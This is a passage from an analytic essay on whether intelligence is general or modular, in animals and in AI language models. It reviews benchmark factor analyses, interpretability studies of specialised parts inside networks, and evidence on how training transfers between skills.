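Burkart and colleagues argue that separate modules can't easily explain G. If minds were made only of modules, each species would have the ones its way of life requires, so a species that is good at finding hidden food needn't be good at deceiving rivals. Specialised skills also need little brain tissue, as insects and fish show, so if G came from a collection of them, it wouldn't necessarily rise with brain size. They conclude that animals, like people, have a mixture of evolved modules and general intelligence.

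They add that general learning can build modules in animals too, as Cannell argued for the human brain. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. If individuals practise different skills, their scores may not correlate even though one learning mechanism built all the skills, so the absence of g doesn't prove that there are evolved modules.

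In one of the critical commentaries published with the article, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch expect to find g in most species, whether or not those species have general intelligence. Harmful mutations, one of the common causes proposed for g in people, would be enough to produce it. Such mutations couldn't produce G, which might come from differences in brain size or in the insulation of nerve fibres. The causes of g and G may therefore be unrelated.

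In another commentary, Ruben Arslan and colleagues make a similar point and suggest checking whether abilities correlate more strongly with one another than with health or body size. They also argue that if a core ability causes g, training it should improve distant abilities. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina doubt that there is a single phenomenon to explain. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexible behaviour varies independently of innovation, problem-solving skill and brain size.

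These objections seem sound against any inference from correlations to a general mechanism. They are weaker against the experiments on attention in mice, where the researchers intervened and the scores changed as a result. No such experiment exists for G, and its correlation with brain size is ambiguous, because a bigger brain could contain either a better general mechanism or larger versions of many separate modules.

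### Gains that evolution makes together

Suppose two species differ only in brain size, and that the larger brain adds 10 points to each of five abilities. If we treated the 10 points in tool use as the original gain, the transfer ratio to the other four abilities would be 1. But if we took an animal from the species with the smaller brain and trained it to use tools, its other abilities might not change at all. Something enlarged all five abilities together, and none of them caused the rise in the others. (Successive generations of AI models call for the same caution, since they often differ in size and training data too.)

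Abilities can improve together even when evolution favours only some of them. If better memory for food helps animals survive, and the available mutations improve memory by enlarging the whole brain, tool use could improve as a by-product. But a mutation that improves only the parts of the brain that handle memory need not affect other abilities. Birds that store food have evolved unusually good spatial memories, which typically don't help them with other problems. Spotted hyenas match some monkeys in social skill, but Burkart and colleagues report no evidence that they do so in other domains. Evolution has therefore produced both broad and narrow gains, depending on what changed in the brain.

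### Culture as a rival explanation

The cultural intelligence hypothesis proposes that humans succeed in so many domains because they are specialised in learning from one another, not because they have an exceptional general mechanism. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and better than both groups of apes on social ones. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

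The result isn't decisive, because humans ran the tests, which probably helped the children most on the social tasks, and because a general advantage might only appear at a later age. But it shows that a child who will later be able to learn algebra and law can still be no better than a chimpanzee at finding hidden food.

Burkart and colleagues defend a broader version, in which culture helps general intelligence evolve. Large brains use a lot of energy and slow down growth, and an animal that has to discover everything for itself may never learn enough to make up for these disadvantages. Learning from others makes a large brain more likely to be beneficial. Kay Holekamp and Risto Miikkulainen object that octopuses are almost entirely solitary and live short lives, yet use tools, play and recognise individual people. Holekamp and Miikkulainen think unpredictable environments explain general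 intelligence better than culture does. Octopuses show that flexible behaviour can evolve without social learning, but they don't show that people could have become so successful in so many domains without it.

In its original form, the hypothesis supports Hanson's account of human evolution, in which a modest change let people accumulate skills over many generations. It also weakens the case for far transfer, because a child can learn both counting and cooking through the same mechanism for learning from others, without either skill improving the other.

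## Correlations across AI models

Primatologists have only about a hundred chimpanzees to study, but developers have released thousands of language models, many of which have been tested on the same standard tests, or benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 15 benchmarks, grouped into maths, coding, reasoning and other, ignoring the size of the gaps between their scores. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in a different category almost as well as it predicts its rank on another in the same category.

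But AI models are an odd population, because a few companies build the best-known ones, train them on overlapping text, and intend each one to beat the last. This could make scores on different tests rise and fall together, whatever goes on inside the models.

### How many factors?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters. Three factors emerged. Comprehension explained 33% of the variance, core language modelling (predicting the next word) 31%, and reasoning 17%. The researchers concluded that language models' capabilities are not "monolithic". However, the statistical fit was poor, which isn't surprising with only two more models than tasks.

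The following year, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an analysis of 591 models and 12 tests. According to Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones. They expected to find four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't fit that structure to the data. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor covered reading and specialised knowledge.

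These two results conflict less than they seem to because, as with the chimpanzees, researchers can describe the same scores with one general factor or with several rotated ones. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could lie behind them. But a single factor would not show that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (r = 0.44) and lower on language modelling (r = −0.50).

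Scores on a more varied set of tests also tend to take more factors to explain. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) compared 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that two components explained 90% of the variance. For 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, eight components explained the same share.

Some apparent abilities of models may come from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. When eight models used the same harness, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance in their scores. When the researchers included other harnesses, they found two main dimensions, one for the model's capability and one for the effect of the harness.

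A strong general factor can save money on testing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. They predicted a model's other scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. The median error was 4.83 points for 27 models newer than the data used to make the predictions. But, as with people's test scores, successful prediction isn't evidence of transfer.

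### Size and release date

Just as mixing pupils of different ages raises correlations, mixing models of different sizes and release dates can produce a general factor. Researchers can correct for this by predicting each score from the model's size or release date, subtracting the prediction, and correlating what is left. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.79, and release date accounts for half of the variance in each. If the tests shared nothing except their relationship to date, they would correlate at 0.5. Removing the effect of date leaves a correlation of

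(0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58

Kearns made a correction of this kind for size, while Krakauer and Louis Zhu, in *One Capability or Many?*, made one for release date.

| Study | Models | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kearns | 4,395 | Number of parameters | Mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 | Release date | Mean correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
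| Krakauer | 19 | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Most of the general factor survives in all three studies. They disagree more about what the surviving part means.

Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. He analysed the scores of open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 kinds of puzzle, from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of objects while people swap them. In his standard analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. He then added size to the statistical model and allowed for the S-shaped relationship between ability and test scores, in which scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then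 flatten out near full marks. With both changes, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the common variance.

The S-shaped curve seems to have caused the general factor to split, because Kearns found almost the same split, 41% and 37%, when he used the curve without removing the effect of size. The split is therefore probably not good evidence that the factor only reflected size. His other evidence is that the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, but that leaves three-quarters of it. Some of the remaining correlation may come from other aspects of scale, such as the amount of training text, which he didn't remove.

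Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026. Developers of leading models mostly no longer publish parameter counts, so he used release dates instead, which explained about half of the differences between models on the first factor. He estimated that the factor's share dropped by 14.9 percentage points, but this is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7, which includes both no drop and one twice as large. Some models also appear several times among his 96 entries, with different settings for how hard they reason. When he kept one entry per model, 89 in total, the drop was 24.1 points.

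Removing the effect of release date can also remove real progress. Newer models have better training data and algorithms. If one of these improvements strengthens a single mechanism that works on every subject, scores on every test will rise over time, and the correction will remove that rise. As Zhu points out, a leaderboard can't separate real progress from the other effects of date.

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one general index. He took four benchmarks that resemble paid work, such as multi-step banking tasks, and predicted each from the other eleven tests. A simple average of those tests explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The mean squared error, in standardised units, fell by 0.037 from about 0.22 (95% interval for the improvement: 0.019 to 0.055). With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall,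 the simple average did better than the three factors. The models probably differ in more than one way, but the extra dimensions add little when predicting their scores.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around the beginning of 2024 and has since weakened. In his account, developers had all been training larger networks on more text, and their models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise. Some trained models specifically for code, some gave them tools, and from September 2024 some released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of his evidence is that the first component's share on four tests, described earlier, fell from 92% to 80%, and then to 64% in the group that includes the reasoning models.

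That last group has only four models, and samples this small produce large first components by chance. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. A share of 64% is therefore hardly evidence of a general factor, let alone of a change in one. Parallel analysis, a common method, checks whether a component is larger than random data would produce. Krakauer says that he couldn't apply it to this group, and that the second dimension he sees there is only suggestive. He could apply it to seven other combinations of models and tests, and found no second component that passed.

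The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, comes from groups of eight and seven models. It may be real, but there is a simpler explanation than specialisation. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and something specific to the test, and the specific part always has a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests then depends on how much the models differ in general ability:

| Variance in general ability | Correlation between tests |
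| --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 / (2.7 + 1) = 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.43 |

These are the three mean correlations that Krakauer found, but in this example no model has specialised, and the models have only become more similar in general ability. We can't tell from so few models whether this happened, but it is plausible. The average score on his five-test battery rose from 59% in the first of these groups to 80% in the second, and models that are all approaching full marks have less room to differ. Krakauer warns that a test becomes useless for factor analysis as the best models reach its ceiling.

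When he pools the models instead of dividing them by date, the first component on the four tests explains more than 90% of the variance throughout. In Zhu's sample, which comes from long after reasoning models arrived, the twelve tests have a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu uses different tests and models, and his sample mixes release dates, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the general factor doesn't seem to have collapsed.

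### Negative correlations from arithmetic

Krakauer's second argument for specialisation uses the scores of 19 models on five tests. He removed the first component from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and their mean was −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models improve in one ability at the expense of others.

Subtracting each model's average score made a negative mean correlation almost inevitable. With only two tests, a model that scores 80 on one and 60 on the other has an average of 70, which leaves remainders of +10 and −10. Any model's two remainders are equal and opposite, so across any group of models they will correlate at −1.

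The same thing happens in a weaker form with more tests. When all the tests have equal weights in the first component, removing it means subtracting each model's average from each of its standardised scores. The K remainders must then add up to zero for every model, so their sum has no variance. If each remainder has variance v and each pair has covariance c, then

Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0

and the correlation between two remainders is c/v = −1/(K − 1). For five tests, this is −0.25. The weights in Krakauer's first component were very nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, so he would have found a mean close to −0.25 whether or not the models traded one ability for another.

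Suppose a developer improves a model's coding score by 5 points and leaves its other four scores unchanged. Its average rises by 1 point. After we subtract the average from each score, coding is up 4 points and the other four scores each appear to be down 1, although the model is no worse at anything.

The differences between the ten correlations are more informative than their mean. After Krakauer removed the first component, competition maths and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59, school maths and short programming tasks at +0.53, and school maths and graduate science at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the first pair as a reasoning cluster and the second as an execution cluster. But the two maths tests fall into different clusters, which suggests that difficulty may matter more than subject. Models probably approached full marks in school maths and short programs while they still had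 a lot of room to improve in competition maths and graduate science. Scores on the easy tests would then level off together while scores on the hard ones kept rising together, even if a single mechanism produced them all.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI uses the general factor to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one number for each model, and Epoch reports results for 264 models. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index number. In Epoch's correlation analysis, the median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, and the lowest was 0.46. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each benchmark helps determine the index.

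Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses an earlier version of the data, with 39 benchmarks, to see what a single number leaves out. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and low if they were good at understanding video and at the hardest maths problems. This component is the "Claudiness" of the title. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

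The post describes two worlds that could produce scores like these. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

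The contingent world would also have a general factor. Suppose there is no transfer between maths, coding and law, and a model gains one point in a domain for each unit of training in it. Three developers have budgets for 10, 20 and 30 units of training per domain, so their models score 10, 20 and 30 respectively in every domain. Every correlation between domains is then 1, and the general factor is the developers' budgets.

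Real developers also have different priorities, which weakens the correlations. If budget differences contribute three times as much variance to each score as priority differences, the correlation between two domains is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The first component of ten tests would then account for 77.5% of the variance, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found with twelve. A developer that spent unusually heavily on coding would produce a smaller second component, much as Claude does.

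Developers don't have to plan this domain by domain, and the 5,452 models tested on MMLU can't each be the result of 57 separate projects, one per subject. Pretraining text covers all the subjects at once, so a developer that buys more text and trains a larger network on it gets a model that is better at both law and chemistry. The network could still be learning law entirely from legal documents and chemistry entirely from chemistry textbooks, with neither helping the other.

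Epoch considers Claudiness a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths without a similar investment there. This seems right, but the evidence is weak because the component barely stood out from noise, and a deep world could still have small differences between companies' models. The negative weights on maths and vision also don't show that Anthropic's work on coding made Claude worse at either. The method makes every later component independent of the first, so if all the weights on the first are positive, the second must have both positive and negative weights.

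Developers' spending may be better evidence of how well training transfers between skills. Epoch notes that developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. If training in maths and coding made a model excellent at accountancy, they would have less reason to pay for accountancy tasks. But a developer might buy those tasks even if transfer were strong, as long as direct training was a cheap way to gain a few more points.

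Models might improve at the same speed in both worlds, at least for a while, but different things would sustain the progress. In the contingent world, somebody has to pay for every gain in every domain, so Epoch expects broad improvement to last only as long as investment in AI keeps growing.

### Tests that could separate the two worlds

Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with no copies of its questions in the training data, and checking whether models' scores on it correlate with their general capability. This is a good idea because no developer, however large its budget, will have paid to train its model for that particular ability. The more capable models should still do better in the deep world, but they should have little or no advantage in the contingent world.

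Such a benchmark is hard to find because developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects a selection effect, in which tests attract more attention if the best models do badly on them. Researchers who collected only famous "unusual" tests would therefore tend to underestimate the correlation. It would be better to choose the tests before seeing any results, and to write them after the models have finished training. Even then, a puzzle that looks new to its author may resemble thousands in the training data.

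*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes fairly close to a test of this kind. It adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern in a grid of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But the picture version of the grid puzzles correlated with the standard benchmarks at only 0.09, which looks more like the contingent world.

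Neither result settles much. With ten models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. On the grid puzzles, the researchers had to switch off step-by-step reasoning in two models that used up their output limits before answering, and switching it off could have changed the ranking. The tests are also old and well known, so the models' training data probably included a lot about them. A study with a hundred models, newly invented tasks and the same settings for every model would be much more informative.

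Comparing models of the same size from the same month would also help. In a mixed sample, larger and newer models might do better on an unusual test just because their training data included more tasks like it. But even matched models differ in many ways. A training experiment on a single model avoids this problem. The model's size, original training data and developer stay the same, so any rise in its scores on the unusual tests must come from the new training.

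## Specialised and shared parts inside AI networks

Test scores can't distinguish Epoch's deep world from its contingent one, but researchers can look inside a network. The most direct way to check whether one mechanism works in many domains is to record the activity of the network's units and switch some of them off.

A typical language model is a stack of several dozen layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each word. A neuron here is a number that the network computes from its input, and a large model has a million or more of them.

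### Disabling parts and comparing the damage

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, 2024) applied a method from brain scanning to 18 language models. The team looked for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words, and disabled the top 1%. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B then continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units disabled, it wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The team also searched for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding people, and found them in only a few of the models.

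*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects to the team disabling units by setting them to zero. This can push the rest of the network into states that never occurred in training, so the units might just be a few unusually active ones that the model needs for everything.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a gentler method on six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they did the following:

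1. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. They gave each neuron an importance score, which is the difference in its activity between the two problems multiplied by the effect of its activity on the answer. If a neuron's activity is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and each unit of activity favours the right answer by 0.2, it scores 0.4.
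3. They picked the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores.
4. They replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity on the other problem in the pair, and measured how much accuracy fell on each of the other 45 tasks.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
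| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The loss averaged 25.9% for pairs of tasks within a domain and 2.5% for pairs across domains. Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results, so the choice of method doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Vocabulary alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, showed the split between language and everything else but not the split between kinds of reasoning.

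The researchers also measured overlap, the number of neurons that two tasks share divided by the number that either task uses. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

The method also makes shared parts hard to detect. A neuron that helps the model read any addition problem is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it scores zero however much the model relies on it. The results are therefore good evidence that models have specialised parts, but weak evidence that they lack general ones.

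Arithmetic and code, which belong to the same domain here, shared many more neurons with each other than arithmetic did with physical reasoning. None of the tasks involved law. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) studied five smaller models, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They found that a model uses similar parts to work out "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different parts when it only has to spell the expression out in words. This suggests that the parts a model uses depend more on its task than on the text it reads.

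### Large parts look general and small parts look specialised

Whether a network looks modular depends on the size of the parts that researchers disable. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two sizes of parts in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, they found the task's circuit, the parts that matter most for it. They then measured how much more accuracy a task lost when they disabled its own circuit than when they disabled another task's.

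The difference was only 0.7 percentage points when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but 29.4 points when they were single neurons. Both results can be true of the same network because different neurons inside one shared part can serve different tasks, as with the patches in brain scans.

But the single neurons weren't stable modules either. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example of a task also mattered for at least half of the other examples. In one 3-billion-parameter model, all six tasks shared 17 large parts, 14 of which were blocks of neurons. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work such as storing knowledge, and that such reuse may help models generalise.

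A specialised mechanism can also be spread over neurons that do other work. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks at patterns of activity across many neurons. In language models, it finds patterns for grammar and for meaning that researchers can disrupt separately, even though the same neurons take part in both.

Low overlap between circuits does not prove that they are separate mechanisms, because measurements of overlap are noisy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 30% to 66% between circuits for different versions of the same task. Li and Subramani found their circuits with two standard methods. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026),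 circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects had different connections but were largely interchangeable.

A network may show clear specialisation for one ability but not for a comparable one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models for neurons specialised in English or Chinese. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

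### Features that several tasks share

Multilingual language models seem to have both shared and specialised parts. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) examines six such models. Disabling a shared core disrupted every language, while disabling the parts specific to one language did less damage, mostly to that language.

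*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that models also use the same units for several kinds of grammatical agreement within a language. Disabling the most important 0.5% of units reduced accuracy by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. With 5% of units disabled, the reductions were 15.2% and 12.7%, so the choice of units matters little when many are disabled.

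Researchers often look for shared parts that no single neuron corresponds to by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to redescribe a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looked for features that matter when a model has to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Several features recurred across four such tasks, and none of them was among the features for recalling which country a city is in.

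A shared feature doesn't necessarily have the same effect in each task. *PULSE* (2026) looked at features that affect how much a model benefits from worked examples. Among features active in exactly two sets of problems, 44.1% helped with one and hurt with the other. The share with mixed effects was 60.9% for features active in three sets and 75.0% for those active in all four. If a coin toss had decided whether a feature helped or hurt in each set, the figures would have been 50%, 75% and 87.5%, so the effects were only slightly more consistent than chance.

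### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models have separate parts by design. In an ordinary network, every token (a word or piece of a word) goes through the same block of neurons in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router. The router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. If a layer has 64 equally large experts and each token goes to four of them, running those four takes a sixteenth of the computation of running all 64.

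Developers use this design mainly because it saves computation. The experts, despite their name, are usually not assigned subjects such as law or chemistry. The router learns where to send tokens during training, and it routes each token separately in every layer, so the words of a single sentence can go to many different experts.

Researchers find out what the experts specialise in by comparing the text each one receives with the text as a whole. If legal documents supply 10% of all tokens but 30% of one expert's tokens, that expert has a preference of 3 for legal text. A 2024 analysis of Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, found little preference for any type of text and concluded that routing depended more on syntax than on topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the analysis on a newer model. A few experts strongly preferred one type of text, but the preference was close to 1 or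 lower for most pairs of expert and text type.

*RouterInterp* proposes that each expert instead covers many small, unrelated topics. An expert might handle dates in contracts, chemical suffixes and closing brackets in code. It would be specialised, but disabling it would cause minor damage in many domains, and improving it wouldn't make the model better at legal work.

According to *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), routing in general-purpose models only weakly matches the subjects that people would recognise, although early studies of multilingual models did find experts that mostly served particular languages. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a domain expert must receive mostly text from its domain and also make words from that domain more likely in the output.

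The specialised parts may be smaller than the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds neurons specialised for one domain inside experts that serve several. Experts with a larger share of one domain's neurons tended to receive more of that domain's text, with typical rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.67. So the networks have some domain structure, but the boundaries between experts match it poorly.

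Developers can also make the experts specialise on purpose. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 model, by AlKhamissi and others, in which the experts specialise as brain networks do. The model's reasoning stayed about as good as before, and people could interpret and steer it more easily. This suggests that a modular design need not make a model worse, but it does not suggest that the design changes how far training transfers.

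### Does overlap predict transfer?

If internal overlap predicted transfer, a developer could estimate, before paying for the training, how far a gain in maths would spread. Some evidence suggests that it does. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) reports that models generalised better between tasks whose important neurons overlapped more. But the overlap increased partly because the researchers trained a larger share of the neurons, which alone could have improved generalisation. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) finds that Arabic shares more neurons with Hebrew than with Swahili, and uses such overlaps to choose which language can help a model with a rarer one.

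In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for dissimilar tasks. They trained four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on one task and tested them on another, such as training on film reviews and testing on translation. Performance on the second task usually fell, and tended to fall further when the tasks shared more parts. Freezing the shared parts during training prevented some of this loss, so changes to those parts probably caused some of it.

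Two results from their 1-billion-parameter model show why overlap alone isn't enough. Both concern CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage:

| Trained on | Overlap with CoQA | Change in CoQA score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (also questions about a passage) | 30.75% | +198% |
| Yelp (judging whether a review is positive) | 30.50% | −53% |

The overlap is almost identical in both cases, but one kind of training nearly tripled the score and the other halved it. Some of the difference may come from the answer format, since a model trained to label reviews may start answering everything with a label.

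What overlap leaves out is the direction in which training changes each parameter. Suppose a network has three parameters, maths training changes them by 2, 1 and 0, and law would improve most if they changed by 1, 1 and 3. For small changes, the effect on law is proportional to the sum of the products:

2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 3

So the model gets better at law. If getting better at law instead required lowering the first parameter by 1, the sum would be −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, and maths training would make the model slightly worse at law. In both cases, maths and law share two parameters. Researchers usually divide this sum by the sizes of the two sets of changes, which gives a number between −1 and 1 called the cosine similarity, or alignment.

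In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in six domains. During training, they repeatedly measured how well each domain's changes to the model aligned with the others', and trained more on the domains that aligned best. Average accuracy was 1.8 and 1.6 points higher, respectively, than with the best alternative schedule. Reading tables aligned best with the other domains, and maths and programming aligned worst. This roughly matched the transfer they saw when they trained on one domain at a time.

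The researchers suspect that maths and programming align poorly because pretraining included so much of both that further training only sharpens existing skills. If so, the domains most useful for self-improvement may be among the least likely to help other domains. But the models also improved at maths and programming when they got less training in them, which the alignment measure didn't predict.

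Another experiment gave a different result for the same pair. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on programming, maths, question answering and creative writing. Training on maths and training on programming changed their shared neurons in similar directions, and training on programming improved maths performance. The changes from maths and question answering conflicted in some layers and agreed in others, so their alignment over the whole network was close to zero, although training on question answering clearly damaged maths performance. Ding and colleagues compared only the neurons that both domains had changed most, while Yang and colleagues compared changes throughout the last four layers. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but the models and training data also differed.

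Alignment can predict transfer for reasons that have little to do with skill. In *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), a related measure identified the best training task for an 8-billion-parameter model 66.7% of the time, about 3.3 times the rate of random guessing. The tasks differed in which words the model had to use as answers. Training the model to answer "no" for true statements and "yes" for false ones made it better at the normal version, because it learned to use one of those two words instead of spreading its guesses over its whole vocabulary.

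The measure did worse in pretraining. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) finds that neither alignment nor the amount of shared text reliably predicts how performance will change on a new body of text. Overall, the direction of changes seems to predict transfer better than overlap does. But most tests used small models and closely related tasks, and none predicted transfer from maths or AI research to a field as distant as law.

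### Interference, repair and recombination

Shared parts are a risk when a developer adds skills one at a time. Ding and colleagues' model scored 66.5 on maths after its maths training, 59.9 after then training on question answering, and 57.7 after creative writing. Training on maths and on question answering changed mostly different neurons (the overlap among the most changed was below 0.19), but the two skills used many of the same ones (the overlap among the most active was 0.515). A few changes to the shared neurons could therefore do a lot of harm to the model's maths.

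The damage was fairly easy to repair. The researchers undid the question-answering changes in a small, selected part of the network and recovered about 3.8 of the 6.6 points of maths accuracy lost in this stage (57.4%), with little effect on question answering. A short extra round of maths training at the end also brought the final model back from 57.7 to 66.0.

Another option is to keep the domains apart from the start. *TFGN* (2026) describes a 398-million-parameter model designed to learn new domains without forgetting old ones. Ignoring sign, the average alignment between the changes for different domains was only 0.04. Python and JavaScript, which have similar syntax, were the exception at 0.42. By the sum-of-products argument, a model like this should show little interference between most domains, but also little transfer.

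Han and colleagues think ordinary models become modular for the same reason: separate neurons let a model learn about one domain without overwriting what it has learned about another. Separate parts can still work together. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse the sentences, guess motives and work out where a bullet came from. Li and Subramani also cite a study in which researchers combined the circuits for simple text edits to produce more complex ones. A modular network could therefore gain a new ability by combining parts it already has, even if training one of those parts doesn't improve the others.

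## Training experiments on people

Psychologists have run transfer experiments on people for over a century. Many of these experiments still use the procedure from *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901). Researchers test people on several tasks, train them on one until they are much better at it, and then test them on the others again.

### Shared elements

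In one of the 1901 experiments, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses, they were much more accurate. Thorndike and Woodworth then tested them without giving the answers. With one exception, people had improved more on shapes like the training rectangles than on other shapes, and some hadn't improved on the tests at all.

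The gains that did carry over had ordinary explanations. If you know what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle, you can compare a triangle with it. The one exception was a person who had noticed a habit of guessing wrong in one direction and now corrected for it with every shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where the two tasks share "identical elements", such as an idea or a habit. (Thomson's sampling model later explained correlations in a similar way, by the elements that two tests have in common.)

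They also asked how small these elements could be. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each area, a single jump like this could easily be luck. But in four of the six series they checked, there were far more large jumps than luck would produce. Apparently a person could get good at judging one area and stay bad at judging the next.

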